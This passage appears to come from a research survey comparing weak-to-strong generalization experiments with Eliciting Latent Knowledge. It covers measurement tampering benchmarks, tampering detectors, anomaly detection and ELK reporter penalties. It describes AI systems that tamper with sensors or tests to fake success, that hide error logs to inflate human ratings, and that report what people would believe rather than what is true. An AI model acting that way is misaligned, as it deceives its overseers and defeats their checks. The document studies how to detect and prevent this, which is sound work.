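*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tests this on open-ended instructions. The supervisors are chat models with 3 billion parameters, before and after further training on preference data (called "unaligned" and "aligned" here). The students are chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The scores are win rates averaged over two benchmarks, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's.

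| Model | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned supervisor | 22.8 | 21.8 |
| Aligned supervisor | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| Strong model before weak-to-strong training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Trained on the unaligned supervisor's answers | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Trained on weak answers with a confidence term | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Trained on the aligned supervisor's answers | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive method | 52.7 | 41.6 |

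(The paper prints 29.6 for the aligned Llama supervisor, but its four win rates average 31.3.)

Plain training on the unaligned supervisor's answers made both strong models much worse. The Qwen student ended up barely better than its supervisor, and the Llama student clearly worse than its own. The aligned supervisor's answers raised the students' scores by less than one point and left both below that supervisor. The confidence term didn't prevent the damage. Training on weak answers also lowered scores on ordinary tests with known answers. On grade-school mathematics, the Qwen model's score fell from 80.4% to 75.3% after plain training on them.

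The contrastive method changes what the student copies. When the supervisor writes an answer, each possible next word gets the score

(1 − c) · ln(p_after / p_before) + c · ln(p_after),

where p_before and p_after are the word's probabilities under the unaligned and the aligned supervisor, and c balances the two parts. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.30 in both versions, and another went from 0.05 to 0.20. With c = 0.5, the first scores −0.60 and the second −0.11, so the method favours the second word, even though the aligned supervisor finds the first more likely. A cutoff removes words that the aligned supervisor considers very unlikely. The student trains on the resulting answers and then learns to prefer them to its own.

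With this method, the students beat their aligned supervisors by 15 and 10 points. Some of that gain comes from better training answers, since the small Qwen model reached 45.5 when it trained on its own contrastive answers. The larger student still scored about 7 points higher. *Allspark* (2026) describes several newer methods that also transfer the change a weak model has learned instead of its whole behaviour.

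Strictly, none of these figures is a PGR, because the experiment has no model trained on correct answers. Open-ended instructions rarely have a single correct answer, so the benchmarks measure what a judge prefers. That is a poor substitute for correctness in ELK, because a judge could prefer a fluent, detailed and false account of the diamond's safety to a short true one.

Long answers don't always hurt the student's performance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) studies interactive tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions and receives a reward from the environment. Strong models trained on a weak model's action sequences consistently beat the fine-tuned weak model. The student even beat a strong model fine-tuned in the standard way when a tree search combined the best steps from several sequences. Outcomes in these tasks are easy to score, which may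 be why good steps could be separated from bad ones.

### Errors that more data would not remove

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (August 2025) examines whether more weak data would solve the problem. It treats a strong model's output as a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas, and alignment as changing how often each concept appears. The weak supervisor's outputs express the right concept but execute it badly.

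The paper proves that, under these assumptions, plain training on weak answers leaves some error no matter how much data there is. For example, if the right value is 10, and the unaligned strong model gives 6 while the weak supervisor gives 8, no average of the two can reach 10. A second approach, label refinement, shows the strong model some weak answers and asks it to write better ones. This also leaves an error, because the strong model can't fully tell which concept the weak answers are meant to show. Both results are consistent with the claim that students exceed their supervisors, since a student can do so and still never reach its ceiling.

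The experiments are consistent with this. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to learn mathematical reasoning when trained directly on the written solutions of three small models. Refinement worked better, but not as well as training on solutions by GPT-4o. In a second test, GPT-4o-mini had to learn a persona from weaker models. Plain training made it less accurate, while refinement kept its accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona.

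A third method did both by sorting the strong model's own answers into clusters, finding the cluster most similar to the weak answers and training the model on that cluster. The strong model thus learned from its own good answers, and the weak answers were used only to select them. The paper presents the underlying procedure as an ideal that may not be practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning.

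The method would not be enough for ELK even if it were practical. Suppose a reporter could produce one cluster of answers as a direct translator and another as a human simulator. Where people have been fooled, the simulator's cluster is closer to their labels, so the method would train the reporter on the simulator's answers.

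## Benchmark answers and a predictor's hidden knowledge

In a typical weak-to-strong experiment, people have already written down the answer to every question. Textbooks cover the science questions, and in reward modelling a rater has picked the better response. ELK's central questions are about a particular situation, such as whether the diamond was still in the vault last night. Nobody has recorded the answer, and the camera footage may be misleading, so the answer may exist only inside the predictor.

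A model can answer a science question by recalling a general fact, but general facts about diamonds wouldn't tell it where the diamond in the ELK example is. Chess puzzles and reading questions are closer to ELK because the model has to work out each answer from a particular position or passage. But the chessboard shows every piece, and whoever wrote the reading question had the same passage as the model.

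Supervisors therefore make mistakes for different reasons in the two settings. In the language experiments, the small model and the large one read the same text, so the small one errs only because it can't work out the answer. A person watching the vault may err for that reason or because the camera doesn't show the tampering.

### Truth, belief and a person's conclusion

A reporter asked about the vault could say what is true, what the predictor believes, or what a person would conclude from the video. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues define an honest model as one that reports what it believes, even if the belief is false.

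Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake. The video shows the fake on the pedestal, so a person concludes that the diamond is there. The predictor has modeled the thief's route and inferred that the diamond is in the thief's van. In fact, the thief dropped the diamond into an air duct on the way out.

| Question | Truth | Predictor's belief | Person's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the diamond? | In an air duct | In the thief's van | On the pedestal |
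| Is it on the pedestal? | No | No | Yes |
| Has it left the building? | No | Yes | No |

A single yes-or-no question can't separate all three, because at least two of the answers must be the same. The question about the pedestal exposes a human simulator. On the question about the building, the human simulator is right by luck, while the direct translator honestly reports the predictor's mistaken belief. An experimenter who scored the reporters against the truth on questions like the one about the building would pick the human simulator, even though it is dishonest.

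The goal of ELK is to find out what the predictor believes. By ARC's standard, a reporter that repeats the predictor's honest mistake hasn't failed, because a counterexample has to involve a model that knows its answer is wrong. PGR is based on how well the student's answers match recorded labels, so an honest mistake lowers it as much as a dishonest answer does.

For most benchmark questions this makes little difference, because the truth, the large model's belief and an educated person's conclusion are the same. As with the college exams, we therefore can't tell from a high score which of the three the student has learned to report. A student could get a high PGR by imitating the people who wrote its pretraining text instead of its supervisor.

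### What the strong ceiling measures

To score a student against the model's beliefs, an experimenter needs an independent measure of those beliefs. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong ceiling should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows". That would be right if training on correct labels drew out all of the model's relevant knowledge and added none. The ceiling is too high if the training also teaches the model something, and too low if it leaves some knowledge unused.

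In each of the following cases, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 84%, so PGR is 0.5. The cases differ only in the accuracy the model could have reached by using everything it knew beforehand.

| Effect of training on correct labels | Accuracy from prior knowledge | Share of the real gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Draws out everything, teaches nothing | 84% | 12/24 = 0.50 |
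| Also teaches something | 78% | 12/18 = 0.67 |
| Leaves some knowledge unused | 90% | 12/30 = 0.40 |

There is some evidence that the largest models learn little from correct labels on language tasks. On seven of those tasks, Burns and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with a prompt containing only five solved examples, and for the largest models the prompt was competitive on many of them. Five examples can hardly teach a model much science, so the largest models' ceiling on these tasks probably reflects knowledge they already had. This argument doesn't extend to smaller models, which did poorly with prompts. It is also weaker for chess, where a model could learn a fair amount from 50,000 puzzles with correct moves.

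Another comparison shows how much of a model's knowledge a method can miss. Burns and colleagues left the large model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its final activations, using correct labels. Average accuracy on a set of language tasks was 72%, against 82% when they fine-tuned the whole model. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the classifier on correct ones, accuracy rose to 78%. The weak labels contained the supervisor's mistakes, so they are unlikely to have taught the model many answers that the supervisor didn't know. More probably, the model already had much of the knowledge, in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use. The 72% figure understated what the model knew, and the 82% figure may too.

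The ceiling can rise even without new labels. In reward modelling, extra unsupervised training on chatbot responses also improved models trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues had to calculate PGR against a higher ceiling. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model learned something from the responses or its existing knowledge became easier to use.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem when they built tests closer to ELK in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They reported two ceilings, both from training on correct labels. Fine-tuning the whole network gives a loose upper bound, because the network may learn new representations. A linear classifier on the existing activations captures only what is linearly available, so it could miss knowledge in a more complicated form. Reporting both is still more informative than reporting a single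 ceiling.

An inaccurate ceiling does limited damage to the published conclusions. The claim that a student beat its supervisor doesn't depend on the ceiling. The ranking of two methods on the same task with the same models doesn't either, since the method with higher accuracy has the higher PGR whatever the ceiling is. But a statement such as "the student recovered half of what the model knows" does depend on it.

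### Answers that were already in the pretraining text

Burns and colleagues worry that their models' knowledge was unusually easy to elicit because much of it was in their pretraining data, a problem they call pretraining leakage. Questions like those in the SciQ science dataset are very probably in the GPT-4 family's pretraining data in some form, so the student may have been trained on correct human answers to them. A future model might learn things that nobody has written down, through reinforcement learning or through its own predictions. Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit.

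This difference affects what the student learns, since a model that had never read such answers would start training from a different point. It may also steer a model towards the wrong target. Roger and colleagues argue that simply asking a language model about the diamond would probably elicit "humans think there is a diamond" in the hardest cases. Its pretraining text contains no example of somebody asking that question and getting an answer that required superhuman understanding.

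The same team's follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case*, applies this worry to the confidence term. The term helps if the truth is more prominent in the model than the supervisor's opinion. But the team considers it very likely that "what humans think" is more prominent than "what is true" in models trained on human text, in which case the term isn't enough. Leakage may therefore make the current experiments easier while making human simulation more likely in future systems.

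To find out whether weak-to-strong training works without leakage, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, a small image model, and the students were two vision models trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without class labels such as "goldfish" or "teapot".

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into everyday categories. AlexNet labelled 40,000 of them, and the experimenters trained a linear classifier on each DINO model's frozen representations to match those labels. They tested the classifiers on another 10,000 photographs.

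| Student | AlexNet | Student, AlexNet's labels | Student, correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The stronger student reached a higher accuracy but a lower PGR, because its ceiling was 11 points higher. Both students recovered about half the gap when trained on weak labels, so a student can beat its supervisor on a task whose answers it has never seen. This is good evidence that the language results don't come only from leakage, but it doesn't show how much leakage contributed. Measuring that would require comparing language models that had read such answers with models that hadn't.

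The experiment with AlexNet and DINO also leaves most of what ELK adds untested. The photographs show the objects, so anyone who looks can see what the student knows. DINO had learned from ImageNet's own training images, which people had collected to illustrate these categories, so human concepts shaped its data even without labels. A linear classifier on features that DINO learned without AlexNet may also be badly suited to copying AlexNet's mistakes, whereas a predictor that models people well would not have this difficulty copying human mistakes.

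### Concepts that the supervisor and the student share

The GPT-4-family models in the original experiment share a general architecture and a pretraining dataset. They probably also share many concepts, which would make it easier for weak labels to indicate the right concept.

In ELK's hardest case, the predictor's concepts don't match ours. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is a set of concepts for describing the world. They arrive at it after considering several ways to give the reporter better training data, all of which still fail if the predictor uses different concepts from ours. They note that other researchers had raised similar problems over the previous decade.

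The difficulty is that an honest reporter has to translate what the predictor knows into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the reporter can search those points for the diamond, as in the earlier example. But if the predictor has no variables for objects or positions, and instead tracks thousands of patterns in how light and vibration will reach the sensors, the diamond's location may follow from these patterns only through a long and obscure calculation. A human simulator doesn't need that calculation, and its model of how people reason doesn't get more complicated as the predictor's concepts get stranger. A learner that prefers simple rules could therefore easily settle on the human simulator.

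Physics has a real case of concepts failing to carry over. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Armstrong describes how physicists gave up the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. They had to find a new framework and extend their earlier results into it, though those results didn't all become wrong. A modern physicist can't directly answer how fast the Earth moves through the ether. ELK sets such unclear cases aside, so its questions have answers, and the problem is to find the translation.

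The mismatch may be rare. Burns and colleagues mention a hypothesis by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions" that are easier to elicit. If he is right, even a very capable predictor might have a variable for the diamond, and the shared concepts in weak-to-strong experiments would be realistic. Those experiments can't show whether he is right, because they use models that already resemble each other.

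The best evidence on how similarity affects weak-to-strong training concerns mistakes and not concepts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much two language models' mistakes overlap, after allowing for the agreement one would expect from their accuracies alone. In simplified form, their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

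Take two models that each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They then share 12 of their 20 mistakes, against 4 if the mistakes were unrelated. (The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers.)

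Goel and colleagues found that differences between what the supervisor knows and what the student knows are crucial to weak-to-strong gains. This complicates the idea that weak labels merely draw out latent knowledge, because some of the gain may come from things the supervisor knows and the student doesn't. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, a developer who supervises one capable model with another may gain less than the older experiments suggest.

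So similarity may both help and hurt. Shared concepts make it easier for the student to see what the labels are about, but shared mistakes leave fewer errors that the student can correct. The measure doesn't reveal anything about ontologies, because models can share concepts and still make different mistakes, or have very different internals and make the same mistake after reading the same false claim. The experiment with AlexNet and DINO suggests that the supervisor and the student don't need the same design or kind of training. But it doesn't test ontology identification either, because its categories were human ones that both models could see in photographs.

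### Measurements that an AI could tamper with

Roger and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, built a benchmark in which the truth is a hidden state and the observations can be wrong, so it resembles the vault much more than a science quiz does. Each item is a text describing a situation, with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some desired outcome occurred. Measurement tampering means interfering with these measurements so that they show success when the outcome hasn't happened.

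The best-known of the four datasets represents the vault in short Python programs. Each program starts with a list, called the vault, that contains a Diamond object. Code for a protector and a robber then changes the list, and sometimes other parts of the program. At the end, the program measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness in the vault, and checks whether a printed description of the contents includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector rewrites the shine and description checks so that they always indicate a diamond. The robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

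| Dataset | Hidden question | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the Diamond object still in the list? | Shine, hardness, printed description |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story really meet its profit target? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records |
| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | Whether an edited version contains positive emotions, predictions or a film reference |
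| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | The results of 5 to 10 tests |

Each item belongs to a trusted set, where every measurement matches the truth, or an untrusted set, where some measurements don't. In the diamond dataset, the trusted set contains 5,000 programs built from 29 simple action templates, none of which can cause a false measurement. The untrusted set adds 76 harder templates. Its 20,000 programs break down as follows.

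- In 8,000, all the measurements are positive and the diamond is there (real positives).
- In 2,000, all the measurements are positive and the diamond is gone (fake positives).
- In 7,000, all the measurements are negative.
- In 3,000, the measurements disagree with each other.

The trusted set corresponds to ELK's easy scenarios. For the untrusted set, the only training signal is the measurements. A developer who treated them as labels would mark all 10,000 positive programs as safe, and a fifth of those labels would be wrong. The true labels for these programs are available only for the final test and for training a ceiling model.

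The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one. If a detector rates three real positives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two fake ones 0.6 and 0.2, it orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does a perfect human simulator, because a model that reports only what the measurements will show would rate real and fake positives the same. PGR on ordinary benchmark questions doesn't guarantee that a human simulator will score poorly.

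### How the tampering detectors work

The simplest baseline fine-tunes a model on the trusted set alone, which is ELK's baseline strategy. Another fine-tunes it to predict the measurements on all the data, which produces roughly what ELK calls a predictor. Most of the other techniques start from this predictor, freeze it, and train a probe, which is a small classifier, on its activations. They differ mainly in which items they use to train the probe.

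- A plain trusted probe learns to predict a positive result on the trusted set.
- Probing for evidence of tampering separates the trusted items from those whose measurements disagree. In the diamond dataset, something must have interfered with the measurements in the latter, so the probe may learn to recognize tampering.
- Dirtiness probing separates trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
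- Probing after concept erasure first removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive. It then trains a probe on the trusted set.

Exclusion fine-tuning changes the whole network. It trains the model to predict the individual measurements on all the data, but trains its overall verdict on everything except untrusted positives. This is meant to make the verdict depend on a shared "diamond" variable rather than on signs of tampering with the measurements.

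Concept erasure is easy to write down. Let n be the direction, of length 1, from the average activation on untrusted negative items to the average on untrusted positive ones. Each activation z becomes

z − (z · n) n.

For example, if n is (1, 0), then (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). Real and fake positives have the same measurements, so whatever distinguishes the two should remain after this step.

### What the detectors achieved

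The table gives each model's size and how well it predicted the measurements, since there is little point in looking for hidden knowledge in a model that can't predict them.

| Dataset | Parameters | AUROC for predicting measurements | Detection of fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 350 million | 0.93–0.97 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | 1.4 billion | 0.91–0.92 | Probing for evidence of tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
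| Text properties | 7 billion | 0.75–0.84 | Probing for evidence and dirtiness probing beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | 2 billion | 0.77–0.80 | No technique clearly improved on the simplest baselines |

On the diamond programs, probing for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues also tried to choose a cutoff without knowing which positives were fake, by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the ratings. They aimed to let through 5% of the fake positives, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

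It is less clear how these results compare with a probe trained on the true labels. Roger and colleagues write in their results section that no technique came close to that probe on the diamond data, but they write in a table and in their discussion that several almost matched it. Their summary post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, takes the less favourable view and calls probing for evidence useful but not robust.

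The results are discouraging for ELK's baseline strategy. Although the labels on the trusted items were correct, classifiers trained on them were often poor at telling real success from fake. On the stories, probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate fake successes higher than real ones. The methods that worked used the structure of tampering as well as the easy cases.

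That structure is the main reason the team expects measurement tampering to be easier than ELK in general. Suppose two cameras watch the diamond and an AI hacks only one. The footage then disagrees, which is evidence of tampering, because an honest attempt to protect the diamond that fails would usually leave both cameras showing an empty pedestal. Tampering that partly fails should therefore leave traces that a detector can learn from. Text properties and function correctness lack this feature, because measurements there can disagree for innocent reasons. For example, a buggy program may pass some tests and fail others without any tampering.

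The team also hopes that faked measurements agree for a different reason than real ones. In a normal case, the predictor might first infer that the diamond is there and then predict each measurement from that. In a fake case, it would have to predict each positive result some other way. Exclusion fine-tuning was meant to exploit this difference, but a partial version that trained only the overall verdict reached 0.90, about the same as the full method, so something else probably explains the method's modest success.

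Some details make the benchmark easier than the vault. The diamond test set leaves out programs in which something interfered with a measurement but the diamond stayed safe, so a detector can do well by noticing interference without working out where the diamond is. In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the "truth" about whether the company's account would really contain the money, so the hidden state is GPT-4's judgment about a fictional plan.

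It's also unclear how well the models understood the programs. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python keywords and other common words with random letters, the measurement predictions and the detectors were both about as accurate as before. The models seem to have relied mostly on patterns they learned during fine-tuning, which may not resemble a person's idea of a diamond in a vault. The detectors also stayed accurate on action templates left out of the training data, so they hadn't simply memorized the templates.

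In the most difficult ELK cases, tampering may leave no traces to learn from. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an army of tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with fakes so convincing that no possible sensor would reveal the swap. If such machines never partly failed, a probe for evidence of tampering would have no failed attempts to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering to supply more examples, but staged tampering has the same limitation as staged thefts.

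The benchmark has had less influence than hoped. In a review under the summary post, a reader noted only two citations at the time and doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. The team concedes in its follow-up post that it has no definition of measurement tampering precise enough to settle whether a dataset has the right structure.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025), a more recent paper, does use the measurement tampering task and reports strong performance on it. It trains a group of classifiers that fit the same labelled data but disagree confidently on some of the unlabelled items. This suits the problem well, because if one classifier has learned "all the measurements are positive", another has to find a different rule, which may be "the diamond is there". Someone still has to choose between the classifiers. In the tampering task,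 developers can recognize the one that just repeats the measurements, but another might have learned "this program looks simple".

Other researchers have pursued the idea that a faked good result has a different cause from a real one. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason why predicted footage shows the diamond in untampered cases, then testing whether that reason still applies to a new case. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes a much simpler test with models that answer accurately when a prompt begins with "Alice:" but follow an unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob:". A simple anomaly detector distinguished the two behaviours with an average AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran a larger study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, and found that no detector was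 effective across all models and tasks. They think such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but need to improve before they are used in high-stakes ones.

### Training an AI on what people can see

In Roger and colleagues' benchmark, hand-written templates and prompts produced the tampering, and no AI was searching for ways to fool the measurements. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what RLHF rewards when people see only part of what happened. They assume that a rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what took place, and rates the outcome she expects. If G(s) is the true value of a sequence of events s, and O(s) is what the rater sees of it, her rating reflects

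G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

where the sum covers every sequence s′ that might have happened and B is the probability she gives it. RLHF trains the AI to maximize G_obs, which can differ from G.

Suppose an AI agent installs software and succeeds half the time. A working installation is worth 10 and a failed one is worth 0. The rater sees only a log. If the log shows an error, she gives 0. If it is empty, she is 90% sure that the installation worked and gives 9. An agent that leaves error messages visible gets an average rating of 4.5. An agent that suppresses them gets 9, because its log is always empty. Both agents deliver an average true value of 5, but training favours the one that hides its failures because its rating is higher. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

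They describe a second failure, overjustification, in which the AI gives up some real value to make a better impression. If the agent prints a detailed log proving that an installation succeeded, its rating rises from 9 to 9.5, but the true value falls from 10 to 9.5 because the log wastes some of the user's time.

The rater in these examples may judge sensibly from what she sees and still be wrong. A weak-to-strong experiment can't produce this kind of error if both models read the whole question, however weak the supervisor is. An experimenter could introduce it by showing the student all of each item and hiding part of it from the supervisor, whose mistakes would then come from missing information as well as limited ability.

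Developers might try to correct for what the rater couldn't see. Lang and colleagues show that if developers know what she observed and how she forms beliefs, her ratings are sometimes enough to work out her true values, up to a constant. In other realistic cases, the ratings fit several sets of values equally well. For example, the rating of 9 for an empty log fits a rater who values a working installation at 10 and a hidden failure at 0, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, but it also fits one who values both at 9. If hidden failures never affect her ratings in any other way, collecting more ratings won't help developers tell the two apart.

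## One retrained network, or a reporter that reads a predictor

When several explanations fit people's ratings equally well, the information needed to choose between them has to come from inside the model. ELK is set up to use that information because its reporter reads the internal state of a predictor that continues to make predictions. A weak-to-strong experiment has only one network, which the experimenter retrains to give the answers.

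Christiano and colleagues attach the reporter to the predictor as a second "head", or output component. This head branches off after the computation that infers what is happening in the vault and before the part that turns this into a video. In ELK, developers may retrain the shared computation, provided the predictor still predicts about as well as before.

A language model ends in an "unembedding" layer, which turns its final activations into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced this layer with a linear classification head with two outputs. They initialised the head with the old layer's weights for the tokens "0" and "1", then trained the whole network on the weak labels. For reward modelling, the new head had one output, the score of a response. In chess, the student still wrote moves as text. It had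 been pretrained to predict the moves people played, and was then trained on the supervisor's choice of best move.

| Part | Weak-to-strong student (language tasks) | ELK |
|---|---|---|
| Output for predictions | Removed | Kept |
| Output for answers | A two-class head | A reporter that answers in ordinary language |
| What lowers the loss | Matching the weak labels | Predicting observations and answering training questions |
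| Condition on prediction | None | About as good as before |

The last row matters because of what counts as knowledge. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs of it. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks a fact, and the model has a lower loss as a result. The predictor's representation of the tampering meets this condition, since the predictor would forecast the video less accurately without that representation.

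On every item the supervisor got wrong, a weak-to-strong student has a lower loss if it gives the supervisor's wrong answer. Knowing the truth about those items doesn't help with the training task, so with enough training the network could lose this knowledge. A predictor that lost track of tampering, by contrast, would start to make bad forecasts, and developers could notice.

### A penalty on reading the predicted video

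The separation also lets developers ask which of the predictor's variables the reporter uses. The direct translator uses the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes before the video. The human simulator needs the finished video, which is furthest "downstream" because the predictor computes it last.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty on reading downstream variables. The reporter can read any of the predictor's activations, but the penalty counts all the computation the predictor needed to produce the ones it reads. This is similar to attaching a question-answering head to every layer of a network and preferring the heads on earlier layers. The penalty also counts the reporter's own computation, because otherwise a reporter could avoid it by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the predictor's computation.

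Suppose the predictor predicts a night in the vault in 100 steps, each using one unit of computation. A thief covers the camera with a fake screen and takes the diamond at step 30. At step 90 the screen rips, so a person watching the whole video learns about the theft. Both reporters correctly say that the diamond is gone, but they use different amounts of computation.

| Reporter | Predictor steps it needs | Its own computation | Total |
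|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Human simulator | 100 | 10 | 110 |

The direct translator can stop once the predictor has computed that there is a theft, but the human simulator can't answer until it has computed whether a person will find out. Both have the same loss on the labels, so the penalty favours the direct translator.

The counterexample is a thief who plans further ahead. At step 20 he tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens. He will take the diamond at step 30, but only if he can do so without leaving any clue. A reporter could answer "the diamond is there" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be there or that a person will believe so. This reporter can establish what the person will believe at step 20, so it stops there and gives the wrong answer. The direct translator can't answer until step 30.

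Training would favour this shortcut only if it saved computation on the training scenarios. People's beliefs are always correct in those scenarios, so the shortcut never causes a wrong answer. Suppose that in 1 scenario out of 50 the person's belief is settled 10 steps before the fact itself. The shortcut then saves an average of 0.2 steps per scenario. Looking for such early stopping points also takes some computation, but each step of an enormous predictor takes so much that the search can save more than it uses.

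The ELK report goes through other penalties in the same way:

| Penalty on | Why it might favour the direct translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, the translation may be more complicated than that model |
| Computation time | The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | The human reasoning needed for the training questions may be cheap |
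| Working with many predictors | A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way | It can memorize a simple description of its own predictor and talk nonsense when attached to any other |
| Inconsistency between situations | A human simulator reports visible tampering but not hidden tampering in a nearly identical scene | It can learn to give stories that pass every check people know how to make |

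Christiano and colleagues found the penalty on computation time more promising than most. They couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to give the direct translator a lasting speed advantage. None of the penalties works in the worst case, though each narrows the range of situations in which training would produce the human simulator.

A weak-to-strong student has little that these penalties could apply to. It doesn't produce a predicted video that a reporter could depend on, and the computation that infers the situation isn't separate from the computation that produces the answer. An experimenter can still regularize the whole network, but Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard methods. The concept erasure that Roger and colleagues used on their tampering benchmark is closer to the ELK penalties,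 and it is possible only because their setup includes a model that predicts measurements.

### Frozen networks and retrained ones

Burns and colleagues also ran their language experiment with the weak and strong models frozen. They trained only new linear heads, or probes, using correct labels for the supervisor's and the supervisor's labels for the student's. Generalization was qualitatively similar to that under full retraining, which gave better results. Because probes are much faster to train, the team used them to try out ideas. The confidence term and the chain of intermediate models both gave their first positive results with probes.

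The frozen version has the same structure as ELK on a small scale. The strong model is the predictor, which still predicts text exactly as well as it did before, and the probe is a very simple reporter. The experiment with AlexNet and DINO also used frozen students, so the claim that students can exceed their supervisors doesn't depend on retraining the network.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, so it can't work out what a person would conclude from a video unless the network has already done most of that computation. This limit rules out some human simulators that a larger reporter could learn. Success with linear probes therefore doesn't guarantee success with a reporter that can answer any question in ordinary language.

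Retraining changes what a probe can read from a network. In the comparison of ceilings described earlier, retraining on weak labels raised the accuracy of a probe trained on correct labels from 72% to 78%, which closed 60% of the gap to the 82% reached by full retraining on correct labels. Both probes were of the same kind and were trained on the same kind of labels, so the difference must come from changes that retraining made to the network's representations.

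The probe's 78% accuracy was also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the retrained network's own answers. The network's activations therefore held information about the correct answers that its output didn't reflect. Burns and colleagues suggest exploiting this by retraining on weak labels first, then using a simpler probe-based method to find the concept. But the probe that reached 78% was trained on correct labels. A probe trained on the weak labels might just reproduce the supervisor's answers.

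For ELK, the change is a problem even when it helps, because a probe on the retrained network shows what that network represents, which may differ from what the predictor represented when it made its forecast. Training that makes one kind of fact easier to read could also make others harder to read, and these experiments tested only the facts the labels covered.

Burns and colleagues tried two ways of limiting how much retraining changed the network. In one, they trained a probe on the frozen network before retraining all its layers, to preserve what it had learned in pretraining. The other, LoRA, allowed only a small, structured update to each layer. Neither improved on plain retraining. This suggests that damaged representations didn't limit the students, but the test items came from the same source as the training items. Earlier research they cite found that retraining often does badly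 on items unlike the training data, which are the items ELK is about.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

The anomaly detectors were tested on distinguishing the accurate answers that models give for "Alice" from the unreliable answers they give for "Bob". Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built these models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023, revised 2024), which more directly tests reading knowledge that a network doesn't report.

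1. They took a dataset of two-way questions with correct answers and added a rule that gives systematically wrong ones. For addition, the wrong rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.
2. They trained a language model to answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and to follow the wrong rule when it contains "Bob".
3. They froze this "quirky" model and trained a linear probe on the activations of one layer. In the main test, the probe saw only the easiest quarter of the questions, always with Alice in the prompt.
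4. They tested the probe on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt, and scored it against the correct answers.

For example, the model should answer "True" for Alice and "False" for Bob when asked whether 23 + 45 = 68, and the reverse when asked whether 23 + 45 = 78. Problems with larger numbers count as harder. In other datasets, Bob assumes that a region's largest city is its capital, or judges a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive ones. Combining 12 datasets with 8 base models of up to 12 billion parameters gave 96 quirky models.

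The probe is trained on Alice's examples, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. Training therefore doesn't determine which of the two the probe will report on Bob's examples, where they differ. ELK has the same ambiguity between two reporters, except that its unwanted reporter follows a person's belief instead of the model's output.

Mallen and colleagues measured success as a share of a gap, with scores in AUROC, as on the tampering benchmark:

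share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

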